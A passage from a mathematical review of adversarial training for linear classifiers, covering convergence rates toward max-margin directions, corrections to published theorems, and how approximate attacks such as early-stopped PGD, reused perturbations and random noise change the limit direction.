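Theorem 6 gives the stronger bound $\exp(h/(1-c))$, but the last line of its proof reverses an inequality. For $h=1$ and $c=0.5$, the theorem implies that the margin stays below 0.5 for the first seven steps, but it is already 0.66 after two. The corrected exponent grows like $h/\sqrt{2(1-c)}$ as $c$ approaches 1, so the bound is still exponential, but in a smaller power of $1/(1-c)$.

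The comparison also changes the starting point. Corollary 1 starts at zero, and from there standard training solves this example in one step, since $w(1)=(\frac12,0)$ already points along $u_2$. A fairer test starts adversarial training at $(0,1)$ too, with the same step size of 1:

| Radius $c$ | Theorem 6 as printed | Standard training, corrected lower bound | Adversarial training, steps taken |
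|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $2\times10^4$ | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | $3\times10^{43}$ | 1,100 | 2 |
| 0.999 | $10^{434}$ | $5\times10^9$ | 3 |

Adversarial training is much faster here because each attacked example is shifted against the current weights. Adding the example therefore subtracts a multiple of $w$, which removes the useless second weight. Clean updates can only make that weight relatively small by increasing the other one.

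The exponential gap occurs from any starting point on the signed examples $(1,2)$ and $(1,-1)$ from the first section. Standard training on them ends up with a second weight of about 0.23 and a margin of about $1-0.23/\log t$, so a margin of 0.99 takes about $10^{10}$ steps. In general, the number of steps this dataset requires is exponential in $1/(\gamma_2-c)$, as Charles and colleagues claimed informally.

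### Fitting past adversarial examples is not enough

Charles and colleagues examine whether the speed comes from the adversarial examples or the gradient steps by studying a different training procedure. In each round, the attack produces an adversarial example against the current weights and adds it to a growing collection. A solver then returns a separator for the original data and the whole collection together. Such a separator always exists because $u_2$ separates all these points with margin at least $\gamma_2-c$. But if the solver may return any separator, the margin can stay small for exponentially many rounds.

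The construction needs only one signed example, $z=(\gamma_2,0,\dots,0)$ in $d$ dimensions. (Their dataset has two inputs, which give the same signed example.) For a target margin $\varepsilon\le c$, let the solver return

$$w_t=\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma_2},\ \sqrt{1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\gamma_2^2}}\;v_t\right),$$

where $v_t$ is a unit vector in the other $d-1$ coordinates. Its margin is exactly $\varepsilon$. The attack against an earlier vector $w_j$ produced the example $z-c\,w_j$, and the new vector gives it the score

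$$w_t\cdot(z-c\,w_j)=\varepsilon-c\,w_t\cdot w_j.$$

This is positive as long as $w_t\cdot w_j<\varepsilon/c$. The solver can therefore keep the margin at $\varepsilon$ for as long as it can find a new $v_t$ that makes a wide enough angle with all the earlier ones. High-dimensional space has room for exponentially many such vectors, since random directions there are nearly perpendicular. Theorem 4 puts the number of rounds at no less than

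$$\frac12\exp\!\left(\frac{C(d-1)\varepsilon^2}{(\gamma_2+\varepsilon)^2}\right)$$

for some constant $C>0$.

The theorem concerns the worst possible solver. A solver that returned the max-margin separator of the clean data would find $u_2$ immediately. The theorem shows that correctly classifying every past adversarial example doesn't by itself guarantee a large margin. The Perceptron also adds up adversarial examples, but each update makes measurable progress along $u_2$, and its bound doesn't involve the dimension.

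### From the margin to the direction

A margin close to $\gamma_2$ forces the direction to be close to $u_2$. By the previous section's argument, the smallest clean score of any $w$ is at most $\gamma_2\,u_2\cdot w$. If a unit-length $w$ has margin at least $c$, the cosine of its angle with $u_2$ is at least $c/\gamma_2$, and the directional error is at most $\sqrt{2(1-c/\gamma_2)}$. So the first result of this section already gives a fast rate for the direction. If training runs for $T$ steps with $c$ within order $1/\sqrt T$ of $\gamma_2$, the margin reaches $c$ and the directional error is of order $T^{-1/4}$.

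Li and colleagues prove a rate of $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, by bounding $r(t)$, the part of the weights perpendicular to $u_2$. They assume that the support vectors span the input space and that there is a $\sigma>0$ such that for every unit vector $\xi$ perpendicular to $u_2$, some support vector $z_i$ has $\xi\cdot z_i\ge\sigma$. Random data from a continuous distribution satisfy the second condition with probability one.

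If $r(t)$ becomes long, some support vector has a component of at least $\sigma$ in the opposite direction, so its score drops by at least $\sigma\|r(t)\|_2$. Under the exponential loss, this example then dominates the gradient and moves the weights back in that opposite direction. The attack shift also shortens $r(t)$, along with the rest of $w(t)$. By Lemma 3.2, $\|r(t)\|_2\le K$ throughout training, where $K$ depends only on $\sigma$ and $\log n$. Since $K$ doesn't depend on the radius, the directional error is small whenever $\|w(t)\|_2$ is large.

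How long can the weights get in $T$ steps? The previous section bounded the length from below by $\frac{1}{\gamma_2-c}\log\frac{1}{nL_c}$. Inserting the bound on the robust loss gives

$$\|w(T)\|_2\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\gamma_2-c}\,\log\frac{\eta(\gamma_2-c)^2(T-1)}{2n}.$$

The radius has two opposing effects here. Bringing $c$ closer to $\gamma_2$ increases the factor in front, because the attack cancels more of each score and the weights must be longer to reach the same robust loss. But it also slows the fall of the robust loss, which shrinks the logarithm. A good compromise is to make the logarithm equal to 1:

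$$\gamma_2-c=\sqrt{\frac{2en}{\eta(T-1)}},\qquad \|w(T)\|_2\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{\eta(T-1)}{2en}}.$$

The length $\|w(T)\|_2$ is now of order $\sqrt T$ instead of $\log T$, and the directional error is at most $\sqrt2K/\|w(T)\|_2$, which is of order $1/\sqrt T$.

### The published choice of radius

Lemma 3.3 of Li and colleagues is a slightly weaker form of the same norm bound:

$$\|w(t)\|_2\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\gamma_2-c}\,\log\frac{t\,\eta(\gamma_2-c)^2}{n^{1+1/\sigma}\log^2t}.$$

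Theorem 3.2 then sets

$$\gamma_2-c=\left(\frac{n^{1+1/\sigma}\log T}{\eta T}\right)^{1/2}$$

and concludes that one minus the cosine is of order $n^{(1+1/\sigma)/2}K\log T/\sqrt{\eta T}$.

With this radius, however, the fraction inside the logarithm of Lemma 3.3 equals $1/\log T$, so the lower bound on the length is negative and therefore trivial. The conference version and poster of Li and colleagues print the same radius. The proofs in the preprint and the conference version use $\log^2T$ instead, which makes the fraction equal to 1 and the lower bound zero, which is also trivial. Multiplying $\log^2T$ by a constant such as $e$ repairs the argument. The length is then at least $1/(\gamma_2-c)$, the value the proof uses later, and the theorem's conclusion holds.

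The printed rate is for one minus the cosine, so it allows a directional error as large as $T^{-1/4}$ up to logarithms, which already follows from the margin argument above. But the proof includes a term $K/\|w\|_2$ for the inner product of $r(T)$ and $u_2$, which is zero because the two vectors are perpendicular. Without that term, one minus the cosine is at most $K^2/\|w(T)\|_2^2$, and the directional error is of order $\log T/\sqrt T$. This agrees with the claim of Li and colleagues that an error of $\epsilon$ takes about $\epsilon^{-2}$ steps, compared with about $e^{1/\epsilon}$ for standard training. For $\epsilon=0.01$ and all constants set to 1, adversarial training takes about $10^4$ steps and standard training about $10^{43}$.

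The argument also depends on the step size staying fixed as $c$ approaches $\gamma_2$. It does, since $\eta=0.02$ meets the requirement of the proof at every radius below $\gamma_2$. (The limit printed in the theorem is up to 36% too generous, because its derivation also reverses an inequality.)

The practical conditions are more awkward:

- The radius depends on $T$, so one must fix the length of the run in advance. Training past $T$ at the same radius brings back the logarithmic rate.
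- One must know $\gamma_2$ to within about $1/\sqrt T$. The usual way to compute it is to solve the max-margin problem, whose solution is $u_2$ itself. If the estimate is too high and $c$ exceeds $\gamma_2$, the weights converge to a finite vector that generally doesn't point along $u_2$.
- The run must be long enough for the formula to give a positive radius. With 100 examples, $\eta=0.02$ and $T=10^6$, even the version without logarithms sets $c$ to $\gamma_2-0.16$, so it requires $\gamma_2>0.16$.
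- The support vectors must span the input space, which fails whenever there are fewer of them than input coordinates.

Theorem 3.2 is more useful as an explanation of why strong attacks speed up convergence than as a method for finding $u_2$. Standard training can also reach a polynomial rate with normalised steps, which change the step size instead of the loss.

### What remains at a fixed radius

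If $c$ stays fixed while $t$ grows, the length of the weights is about $\log t/(\gamma_2-c)$. When the support vectors pull the weights sideways in opposing directions, $r(t)$ settles at a nonzero limit $r_*$, which is the same as in standard training. The directional errors are then approximately

$$\frac{\gamma_2\|r_*\|_2}{\log t}\ \text{ for standard training and }\ \frac{(\gamma_2-c)\|r_*\|_2}{\log t}\ \text{ for adversarial training.}$$

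At $c=0.95\gamma_2$, adversarial training reduces the error by a factor of 20, so standard training would need about $t^{20}$ steps to match $t$ adversarial ones. But both rates are still logarithmic. The advantage takes time to appear because the approximation requires $t$ to be well above $1/(\gamma_2-c)^2$.

Data with a single support vector behave differently, as the following derivation shows (it is a calculation for one example, not a theorem from either group). Take $z=(\gamma_2,0)$ with the exponential loss in continuous time, and write $w=(a,b)$ with $b>0$. If $s$ is the attacked score, then

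$$\frac{da}{dt}=e^{-s}\left(\gamma_2-\frac{c\,a}{\|w\|_2}\right),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=-e^{-s}\,\frac{c\,b}{\|w\|_2}.$$

Late in training, $\|w\|_2$ is close to $a$. Dividing the second equation by the first gives

$$\frac{db}{da}\approx-\frac{c}{\gamma_2-c}\cdot\frac ba,\qquad\text{so } b \text{ is proportional to } a^{-c/(\gamma_2-c)}.$$

The directional error is about $b/a$, and $a$ grows like $\log t/(\gamma_2-c)$. Hence

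$$\text{directional error}\ \propto\ (\log t)^{-\gamma_2/(\gamma_2-c)}.$$

Without an attack the exponent is $-1$, the usual rate. With an attack, the second weight shrinks to zero instead of staying put. The two equations also have an exact solution for the path. If $\varphi$ is the angle between $w$ and $u_2$, then $\|w\|_2\sin\varphi$ is proportional to $\tan(\varphi/2)^{c/\gamma_2}$. For $\gamma_2=1$ and a start at $(0,1)$, this gives the following errors:

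| Training time $t$ | $c=0$ | $c=0.5$ | $c=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | 0.14 | 0.0041 | $1.6\times10^{-6}$ |
| $10^6$ | 0.072 | 0.00081 | $3.3\times10^{-8}$ |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.036 | 0.00018 | $1.3\times10^{-9}$ |

These errors are tiny, but they still shrink as a power of $\log t$. At $c=0.5$, squaring the number of steps from $10^6$ to $10^{12}$ reduces the error only by a factor of about 4.5. Theorem 3.2 does not cover this example, because one support vector cannot span the plane.

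### The clean loss

Li and colleagues prove a second speed-up, for the loss on the unperturbed examples. Since $L(w)=e^{-c\|w\|_2}L_c(w)$ for the exponential loss, a length of order $\sqrt T/\log T$ makes the clean loss exponentially small. Corollary 3.2 gives

$$L(w(T))=O\big(\exp(-\mu\sqrt T/\log T)\big),$$

where $\mu$ depends on the data and the step size. The clean loss of standard training falls only like $1/T$. At a fixed radius, the same identity makes the clean loss fall like $t^{-\gamma_2/(\gamma_2-c)}$, or $t^{-20}$ for $c=0.95\gamma_2$.

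This speed-up is the largest but the least informative, because a small clean loss mostly reflects a long weight vector. Greater length improves the classifier only by making the vector's perpendicular component small relative to the whole.

### The experiments

Li and colleagues tested the $\ell_2$ speed-up on their four-point dataset, for which $\gamma_2=1$ and $u_2=(0,1)$. They ran both methods for 25,000 steps, standard training with $\eta=1$ and adversarial training with $c=0.95$ and $\eta=0.1$. The robust loss of adversarial training fell about as fast as the clean loss of standard training. Adversarial training had a far lower clean loss than standard training, and its weights grew much faster and turned towards $u_2$ sooner.

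In an approximate continuous-time calculation with these settings, adversarial and standard training differ far more in clean loss than in directional error. After 25,000 steps, the weights have length about 35 under adversarial training and 10 under standard training. The clean losses are below $10^{-14}$ and about $4\times10^{-5}$, respectively, while the directional errors are about 0.03 and 0.11. The adversarially trained classifier is thus about four times closer to $u_2$, even with a step size ten times smaller.

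The experiment used a radius fixed in advance, so it illustrates the constant-factor gain but doesn't test the $1/\sqrt T$ rate. For this dataset, $\sigma=0.5$ and $n^{1+1/\sigma}=64$. The repaired formula of Theorem 3.2 would set $\gamma_2-c$ to about 2.7, which is impossible when $\gamma_2=1$. The formula without logarithms gives a radius of about 0.91, close to the 0.95 used in the experiment.

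They also trained networks with one hidden layer to tell the handwritten digits 2 and 9 apart, approximating the attack with 20 gradient steps. Adversarial training again reduced the clean training loss faster and raised the training accuracy sooner, but its lead shrank as the network became wider. Li and colleagues suggest that wider networks have larger margins and would need a larger radius to show the same effect. The linear theory doesn't cover these networks, and the measurements were made only on the training images.

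Charles and colleagues compared radii of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on two datasets. The synthetic dataset has 50 points from each of two circles of radius 1, centred at $(2,0)$ and $(-2,0)$, plus the points $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, which make $\gamma_2=1$. Training started from the weights $(0,1)$. The only support vector is the signed example $(1,0)$, so this dataset is the one-point example with extra data further from the boundary, and it favours adversarial training for the reason given above. The other dataset contains the setosa and virginica species from the Iris flower data and has $\gamma_2\approx1.22$. Training on it started from random weights.

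For each radius, they chose the constant step size, at most 0.1, that gave the lowest robust loss over 500 iterations. On both datasets, adversarial training quickly reached a margin equal to its radius and then slowed down, as a polynomial bound up to $c$ and a logarithmic approach to $\gamma_2$ would predict. Larger radii generally gave larger margins at any given iteration. The single-example version behaved much the same, with a noisier margin on the Iris data. Adversarial training also reduced the clean loss faster than standard training did, although it was minimising the robust loss.

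The cap on the step size may have slowed standard training, but probably not by much, since its error depends on the step size only through $\log(\eta t)$. A more serious limitation is that the largest radius was only 75% of $\gamma_2$ on the synthetic data and about 61% on the Iris data. The bounds differ most when $c$ is very close to $\gamma_2$, and the growth in the number of steps there was not measured in these runs.

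## What changes when the training attack is only approximate

The theorems so far assume that every update uses the worst perturbation in the ball. In practice, attacks usually search for it with a few gradient steps. On a linear model, the common search methods find it exactly. Attacks that stop early, use the wrong norm, reuse perturbations or consist of random noise do not, and each can change the limit. No published theorem appears to give the limit direction for approximate attacks in general. The limits below without a source are calculations, mostly for the signed example $z=(10,1)$.

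### Attacks that are exact on a linear model

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x\,\ell(y\,x\cdot w)=-\,|\ell'(y\,x\cdot w)|\;y\,w.$$

For a linear model, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input always points in the direction of $-yw$, though its length depends on the input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every coordinate by $c$ in the direction of the gradient's sign, which gives $x-c\,y\operatorname{sign}(w)$. No $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of size at most $c$ increases the loss more, so a single step finds the worst-case attack.

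Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and projects back onto the ball whenever a step leaves it. In the $\ell_\infty$ version that Feng and Paudice define, each step moves every coordinate by $\alpha$. Starting from the clean input, $K$ steps are exact once $K\alpha\ge c$. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) notes that the search can also start at a random point of the ball. A coordinate may then start as far as $2c$ from its target, so $K$ steps are guaranteed to be exact only if $K\alpha\ge2c$.

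With $\ell_2$ attacks and steps of length $\alpha$ along the normalised gradient, $K\alpha\ge c$ is again enough to make the attack exact if the search starts from the clean input. From a random start, the attack usually never becomes exact. Near the target, each step and projection multiplies the remaining error perpendicular to the gradient by about $c/(c+\alpha)$, so the error shrinks geometrically but doesn't reach zero.

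These conditions also help interpret the neural-network experiments of Li and colleagues, which used 20 attack steps of size 0.01. For their $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1, sign steps would travel up to 0.2, enough to reach the worst-case perturbation of a linear model from any starting point. For their $\ell_2$ radius of 2.8, normalised steps would cover only about 7% of the radius.

Unnormalised gradient steps have a different problem, which is that they shrink as the classifier's outputs grow. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) shows that the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanishes on correctly classified points as the outputs are scaled up. In finite precision the gradient eventually becomes exactly zero, and PGD gets stuck. Adversarial training on separable data scales the outputs up by itself. For $z=(10,1)$, a fixed number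 of unnormalised steps produces a shift that falls roughly like $\log t/t$. Because the shift tends to zero, training converges to the standard limit, $u_2$.

### How accurate the attack has to be

Suppose the attack subtracts a vector $e_i$ from signed example $i$, with $\|e_i\|_q\le c$. This lowers the example's score by $e_i\cdot w$, while the exact attack lowers it by $c\|w\|_p$. The shortfall is the difference, $c\|w\|_p-e_i\cdot w$. If the shortfall is at most a constant $E$ for every example at every step, the direction of $w$ still converges to $u_{2,q}(c)$ for the logistic loss with any constant step size.

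This follows from the first stage of the argument by Feng and Paudice:

- Every permitted shift leaves $u_{2,q}(c)$ with a score of at least $\gamma_{2,q}(c)$, so each update still makes progress along that direction.
- At any comparison point, the loss on the shifted examples is at most the robust loss, so the inequality for the distance to that point still holds.
- Some example has an attacked score at most $E$ higher than under the exact attack. The guaranteed growth of $e^{\gamma a(t)}$ per step, where $\gamma=\gamma_{2,q}(c)$ and $a(t)$ is the component along the limit, therefore falls by a factor of $e^{-E}$ but stays positive.

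The directional error is again of order $1/\sqrt{\log t}$. Because the weights grow like $\log t$, the shortfall stays bounded only if the fraction of the damage the attack misses shrinks like $1/\log t$. An attack that always achieves 95% of the possible damage doesn't meet this condition.

The next table compares several training perturbations for $z=(10,1)$ at radius 2, where the exact $\ell_\infty$ attack leads to $u_\infty=(1,0)$.

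| Training perturbation | Limit direction | $\ell_\infty$ margin |
|---|---|---|
| Exact $\ell_\infty$ attack | $(1,0)$ | 10 |
| $\ell_\infty$ search stopped after five steps of 0.1 | $(19,1)$ | 9.55 |
| Exact $\ell_2$ attack | $(10,1)$ | 9.18 |
| Exact $\ell_1$ attack | $(8,1)$ | 9.00 |
| $\ell_\infty$ attack computed once and reused | $(8,-1)$ | 8.78 |

### Stopping early

A search that starts at the clean input and stops with $K\alpha<c$ is an exact attack with the smaller radius $K\alpha$. Five steps of 0.1 therefore give the limit for radius 0.5, even if the user specified a larger radius. For $\ell_2$ attacks the limit is still $u_2$, though training generally approaches it more slowly. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks the limit moves back along the path towards $u_2$.

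Stopping the attack early can also hide a radius that is too large. At $c=12$, above $\gamma_\infty=10$, the training loss under the exact attack is minimized at zero weights. But five steps of size 0.5 reach only radius 2.5, so the weights diverge along $(1,0)$ and the training loss goes to zero. This shows only that the classifier withstands perturbations of radius up to 2.5 on the training data.

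### The wrong norm or a restricted attack

Training against an exact attack in another norm leads to the limit for that norm. If the threat is an $\ell_\infty$ attack, training with $\ell_2$ perturbations is no better than standard training, because both converge to $u_2$. In Feng and Paudice's example with 10,000 small coordinates, $u_2$ has an $\ell_\infty$ margin of 0.049 out of a possible 2. On $z=(10,1)$, training against $\ell_1$ attacks gives an even smaller $\ell_\infty$ margin than training against $\ell_2$ attacks, because it evens out the weights, while robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks requires concentrating them.

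Lyu and Zhu (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the product of the weight matrices in an adversarially trained deep linear network converges to the max-margin direction of the original data. With a single layer, the weight vector converges to this direction under $\ell_2$ attacks but not under $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

Li and colleagues compared $\ell_\infty$ attacks with $\ell_{1000}$ attacks, whose norm is nearly correct (see the section on convergence). The directional convergence rates of the two runs differed only slightly.

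The closed-form perturbation explains why. For $q=1000$, it shifts coordinate $j$ by $c\,(|w_j|/\|w\|_p)^{1/999}$. A coordinate whose weight is 1% of the norm still gets 99.5% of the full shift, and the shift falls to half only when the weight is about $10^{-301}$ of the norm. In a calculation with the experiment's settings, the first weight settles at about 0.24 under the $\ell_\infty$ attack and less than 2% higher under the $\ell_{1000}$ attack. But because $u_2$ and $u_\infty$ coincide on this dataset, the experiment can't show how sensitive the limit is to the choice of norm.

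An attack may also be unable to reach part of the ball, for example because it changes only certain coordinates. Let $A$ be the closed, bounded set of vectors that it can subtract from a signed example. The most it can take off a score is the support function of $A$,

$$h(w)=\max_{e\in A}\ e\cdot w,$$

which replaces $c\|w\|_p$ throughout. Since $h$ is convex and doubles when $w$ doubles, the convergence argument still applies. The limit is the unit-length $w$ with the largest value of $\min_iz_i\cdot w-h(w)$, provided that value is positive.

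Suppose the attack can change only the second coordinate of $z=(10,1)$, by up to 2. Then $h(w)=2|w_2|$, and the limit is $(1,0)$, the same as for the full attack. If the attack can instead change only the first coordinate by up to 2, the limit is $(8,1)$, which is less robust to $\ell_\infty$ attacks than the standard limit. Searching a larger part of the ball doesn't always help, because the attack on the second coordinate alone gives the best possible margin, and letting it also change the first coordinate by up to 9.5 gives the same limit.

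If an attack can only increase the inputs, the signed examples of the two classes move in opposite directions, so each class needs its own support function.

### Perturbations computed once and reused

Computing perturbations is the slow part of adversarial training, and storing them for reuse saves time. If training computes them once and never updates them, the rest of the run is standard training on a shifted dataset. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues then implies that the classifier converges to the $\ell_2$ max-margin direction of the shifted data.

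For $z=(10,1)$ and $c=2$, the first clean step makes both weights positive. The attack computed at that point subtracts $(2,2)$ and leaves $(8,-1)$, so training learns a negative weight for the second coordinate, which is the wrong sign. An up-to-date attack would then add 2 to that coordinate, pushing its weight back up. Because the stored perturbation stays fixed, the limit is $(8,-1)$, whose $\ell_\infty$ margin is below the 9.18 of standard training.

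An approximate attack can reduce the margin only so far. If training shifts each coordinate by at most 2, the shifted example stays between 8 and 12 in the first coordinate and between $-1$ and 3 in the second. Weights that start at zero are sums of positive multiples of such vectors, so their direction lies between $(8,-1)$ and $(8,3)$. The $\ell_\infty$ margin is therefore at least about 7.55.

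Recomputing the perturbations every $k$ steps restores the exact limit for every dataset and attack norm. If $w(s)$ are the weights at the last recomputation, the shortfall at time $t$ is at most $2c\,\|w(t)-w(s)\|_p$. Each step has bounded length under the logistic loss, so the shortfall stays bounded for any fixed $k$ and the criterion above applies.

However, if the refreshes become too rare, the direction of the weights may never converge. Suppose they come at steps 10, 100, $10^4$, $10^8$ and so on, each the square of the last. The weights grow like $\log t$, which doubles between refreshes, so the sideways movement in each interval stays comparable to the length of the weights. In a continuous-time calculation for the same example, the ratio of the second weight to the first keeps swinging between about $-0.06$ and 0.15.

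Keeping old perturbations alongside new ones also works here. Standard training on $(8,-1)$ and $(8,3)$ together converges to $(1,0)$, because the point of their convex hull nearest to the origin is $(8,0)$. This is consistent with the theorem of Charles and colleagues about growing collections of adversarial examples, because their theorem allows the solver to return any separator, while gradient descent returns the max-margin one.

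### Random noise instead of an attack

When training uses random noise, the limit depends on whether the noise is drawn once or redrawn at every step. In *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019) studied noisy copies that are drawn once and added to the original data. They asked what $\ell_2$ margin on the original data is guaranteed for every linear classifier, possibly with an intercept, that separates the enlarged set.

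Guaranteeing a positive margin takes at least $d+1$ added points. If they are well chosen, $d+1$ points can guarantee the best possible margin, but choosing them requires knowing the max-margin separator. If all the added points must lie within a fixed distance of the original ones, some datasets need at least as many added points as original ones.

Random noise is far less efficient because in high dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. For noise vectors of length $r$ and $N$ added points, Rajput and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the guaranteed margin is at most

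$$r\,\sqrt{\frac{2\log N+2\log(1/\delta)}{d}}.$$

With 10,000 coordinates, a million added points and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is 6% of $r$. Raising it to half of $r$ would take more than $10^{540}$ added points.

Longer noise vectors help until the noisy data stop being separable. In the same setting, the data almost certainly remain separable with noise up to 19 times as long as the maximum margin. With a well-chosen noise length, a number of points polynomial in the dimension and the dataset size is enough to guarantee a constant fraction of the maximum margin. If two original points are $2\gamma_2$ apart and one of them has at least $16d$ noisy copies, noise longer than about $15\sqrt d\,\gamma_2$ makes the data inseparable with high probability. Gradient descent can achieve a larger margin than these results guarantee, because the guarantees must hold even for the worst separator.

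Noise drawn afresh at every step has a different effect. Take the exponential loss averaged over the draws, with independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. The average multiplies the clean loss by $e^{\sigma^2\|w\|_2^2/2}$, so training minimises

$$\log L(w)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\|w\|_2^2.$$

For a single example, the minimiser is $z/\sigma^2$, which is finite and points along $u_2$, so in this case Gaussian noise gives no more protection than standard training. With several examples, the minimiser is still finite, but its direction depends on $\sigma$ and approaches $u_2$ only as $\sigma$ tends to zero. The squared penalty matches Bishop's 1995 result, cited by Rajput and colleagues, that training with noise is equivalent in expectation to Tikhonov regularisation, a squared $\ell_2$ penalty.

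Bounded noise behaves differently because no draw can lower a score by more than the worst-case attack does. Suppose each coordinate's noise is uniform between $-c$ and $c$. On average, it then lowers the pull on a positive weight $w_j$ from $z_j$ to

$$z_j-\Big(c\coth(c\,w_j)-\frac1{w_j}\Big),$$

up to a factor common to all the weights. The expression in brackets starts at zero and rises to $c$ as $w_j$ grows. For $z=(10,1)$ and $c=2$, the second weight settles at about 0.9 while the first grows without bound, so the limit is $(1,0)$, as it is for the exact attack. Under the exponential loss, large weights let the most damaging draws dominate the average, however rare they are.

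In high dimensions, training cannot reach this limit in practice. With 100 equal weights, the chance that a uniform noise draw does at least 90% of the worst-case damage is below $10^{-86}$. While the weights are small, uniform noise acts like a squared $\ell_2$ penalty with $\sigma^2=c^2/3$.

The same averaging applies to an $\ell_\infty$ search that starts from a new random point each time and stops too early. With a total step of $c$, the average shift per coordinate is $\tfrac34c$, but each coordinate reaches the full shift in half the draws. Those draws dominate late in training, so the averaged updates for a single example lead to the exact limit.

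### When no penalty describes the attack

The exact attack subtracts a subgradient of the convex function $c\|w\|_p$, and a restricted attack subtracts a subgradient of its support function. In both cases, gradient descent therefore minimises a fixed convex loss. A general search procedure may produce shifts that are not subgradients of any function, and then there may be no margin problem for training to solve.

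An $\ell_2$ attack of radius 2 in the plane that always aims 30 degrees away from the correct direction achieves 87% of the possible damage. Its shifts are not the gradient of any penalty, because the work done by a gradient field around any closed loop is zero, while the work done by these shifts around the unit circle is $\pm2\pi$.

For $z=(10,1)$, the weight direction still converges, to a vector $u$ for which the shifted example is parallel to $u$. If the attack subtracts a vector turned 30 degrees anticlockwise from the weights, the limit is $(1,0)$, with $\ell_\infty$ margin 10. If the vector is turned clockwise, the limit is $(99,20)$, with margin 8.49. Both attacks lower the score by $1.73\|w\|_2$, so the size of the drop alone doesn't determine the limit.

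In three dimensions, a fixed attack rule can prevent the direction of the weights from converging. Let $z=(0,0,10)$, and let $r$ be the vector of the first two weights, initially nonzero. Suppose the rule adds two unit vectors to the example, one along $r$ and one perpendicular to it in the plane of the first two coordinates. The length of $r$ then grows in proportion to the third weight, so $r$ never becomes negligible. It also turns through an angle that grows like $\log\|r\|_2$, so the direction of the weights circles the third axis forever. One full turn takes a 535-fold increase in $\log t$, so the lack of a limit would not be visible in any actual run.

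### Published guarantees for inexact attacks

The closest published results bound the robust error or the margin. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) covers sufficiently wide networks trained with any attack algorithm. It bounds the loss under the training attack by the lowest worst-case loss in a region around the starting weights, so a stronger attack could still cause a higher loss.

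*Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) also analyses the attack itself, on separable data with $\ell_2$ perturbations. Its results for two-layer networks include linear predictors as a special case. The usual attack maximises $\log(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the score. Up to a constant factor, this is an upper bound on the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a misclassified example and 0 otherwise. Mianjy and Arora argue that an attack should maximise a lower bound instead, and their PGD attack uses $-\log(1+e^s)$. This function is steepest where the classifier is confidently correct, which is where the gradient of the usual loss vanishes.

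One of their lemmas holds for any perturbation inside the ball and shows that training eventually fits the perturbed examples. A robustness guarantee additionally requires enough attack steps. For linear predictors, with inputs of length at most $R$ and data of margin $\gamma$, they prove that

$$\frac{128\,(R+c)^2}{(\gamma-c)^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

training steps produce an iterate with expected robust error of at most $2\varepsilon$. For $R=1$, $\gamma=0.2$, $c=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, that is about 6 million steps for an error of at most 10%. The required number of attack steps grows with the squared norm of the weights, because the permitted attack step shrinks. The theorem gives no limit direction. On a linear model, one normalised step from the clean input would make the attack exact.

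The nearest result about the limit itself comes from Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods*. They describe training as a repeated game in which one player chooses the weights, another reweights the examples, and one further player per example chooses its perturbation. A player's regret is the extra loss it incurs compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. If $C_T$ is the average regret of all the players after $T$ rounds, the smallest attacked score of the normalised weights is at least

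$$\gamma_{2,q}(c)-\frac{4C_T}{\gamma_{2,q}(c)^2}.$$

An imperfect attack thus doesn't change the limit of training if its average regret and those of the other players go to zero. The average regret of a search that always stops at half the radius doesn't go to zero, which is consistent with training reaching a different limit.

The theorem requires the radius to be below the $\ell_q$ margin of $u_2$, so for $z=(10,1)$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks the limit is 9.18 instead of 10. The theorem also doesn't cover approximate attacks that shift the signed examples differently. The game gives every perturbation the same weight, $1/n$, whereas gradient descent weights each perturbation by the current loss on its example. The two agree when all the signed examples receive the same shift, as they do under the exact attack.

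The theory for homogeneous networks, whose output scales by a fixed power of the factor used to rescale the weights, requires the attack to be scale invariant: rescaling the weights must leave the perturbation unchanged. *Transformed Low-Rank Parameterization Can Help Robust Generalization for Tensor Neural Networks* (2023) extends an adversarial margin-maximisation result to tensor networks under this condition, and shows that FGSM and the usual $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ versions of PGD satisfy it. On a linear model, scale invariance alone doesn't ensure that training maximises the margin under its own attack. The misaimed $\ell_2$ attack is scale invariant, and the margin under it is largest along $(10,1)$, but training converges to $(1,0)$ or $(99,20)$.

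## Other optimisers, and robustness on new data

Gradient descent with an exact $\ell_q$ attack converges to $u_{2,q}(c)$, the max-margin classifier for a mixture of the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_p$ norms. The $\ell_p$ part comes from the attack. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues keep the attack but change the optimiser's steps, and show that the $\ell_2$ part comes from the optimiser. They also find that which of the resulting classifiers best withstands attacks on new data depends on how sparse the data are.

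### Steepest descent on the robust loss

Theorem 4.3 of Tsilivis and colleagues concerns steepest descent in the $\ell_r$ norm on the robust exponential loss, with infinitesimal steps. For every $r\ge1$ and every starting point,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\ \min_i\frac{z_i\cdot w(t)-c\|w(t)\|_p}{\|w(t)\|_r}\ =\ \Gamma,\qquad \Gamma=\max_{w\ne0}\ \min_i\frac{z_i\cdot w-c\|w\|_p}{\|w\|_r}.$$

Training thus approaches a solution of

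$$\min_w\ \|w\|_r\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_i\cdot w-c\|w\|_p\ge1\ \text{ for all } i,$$

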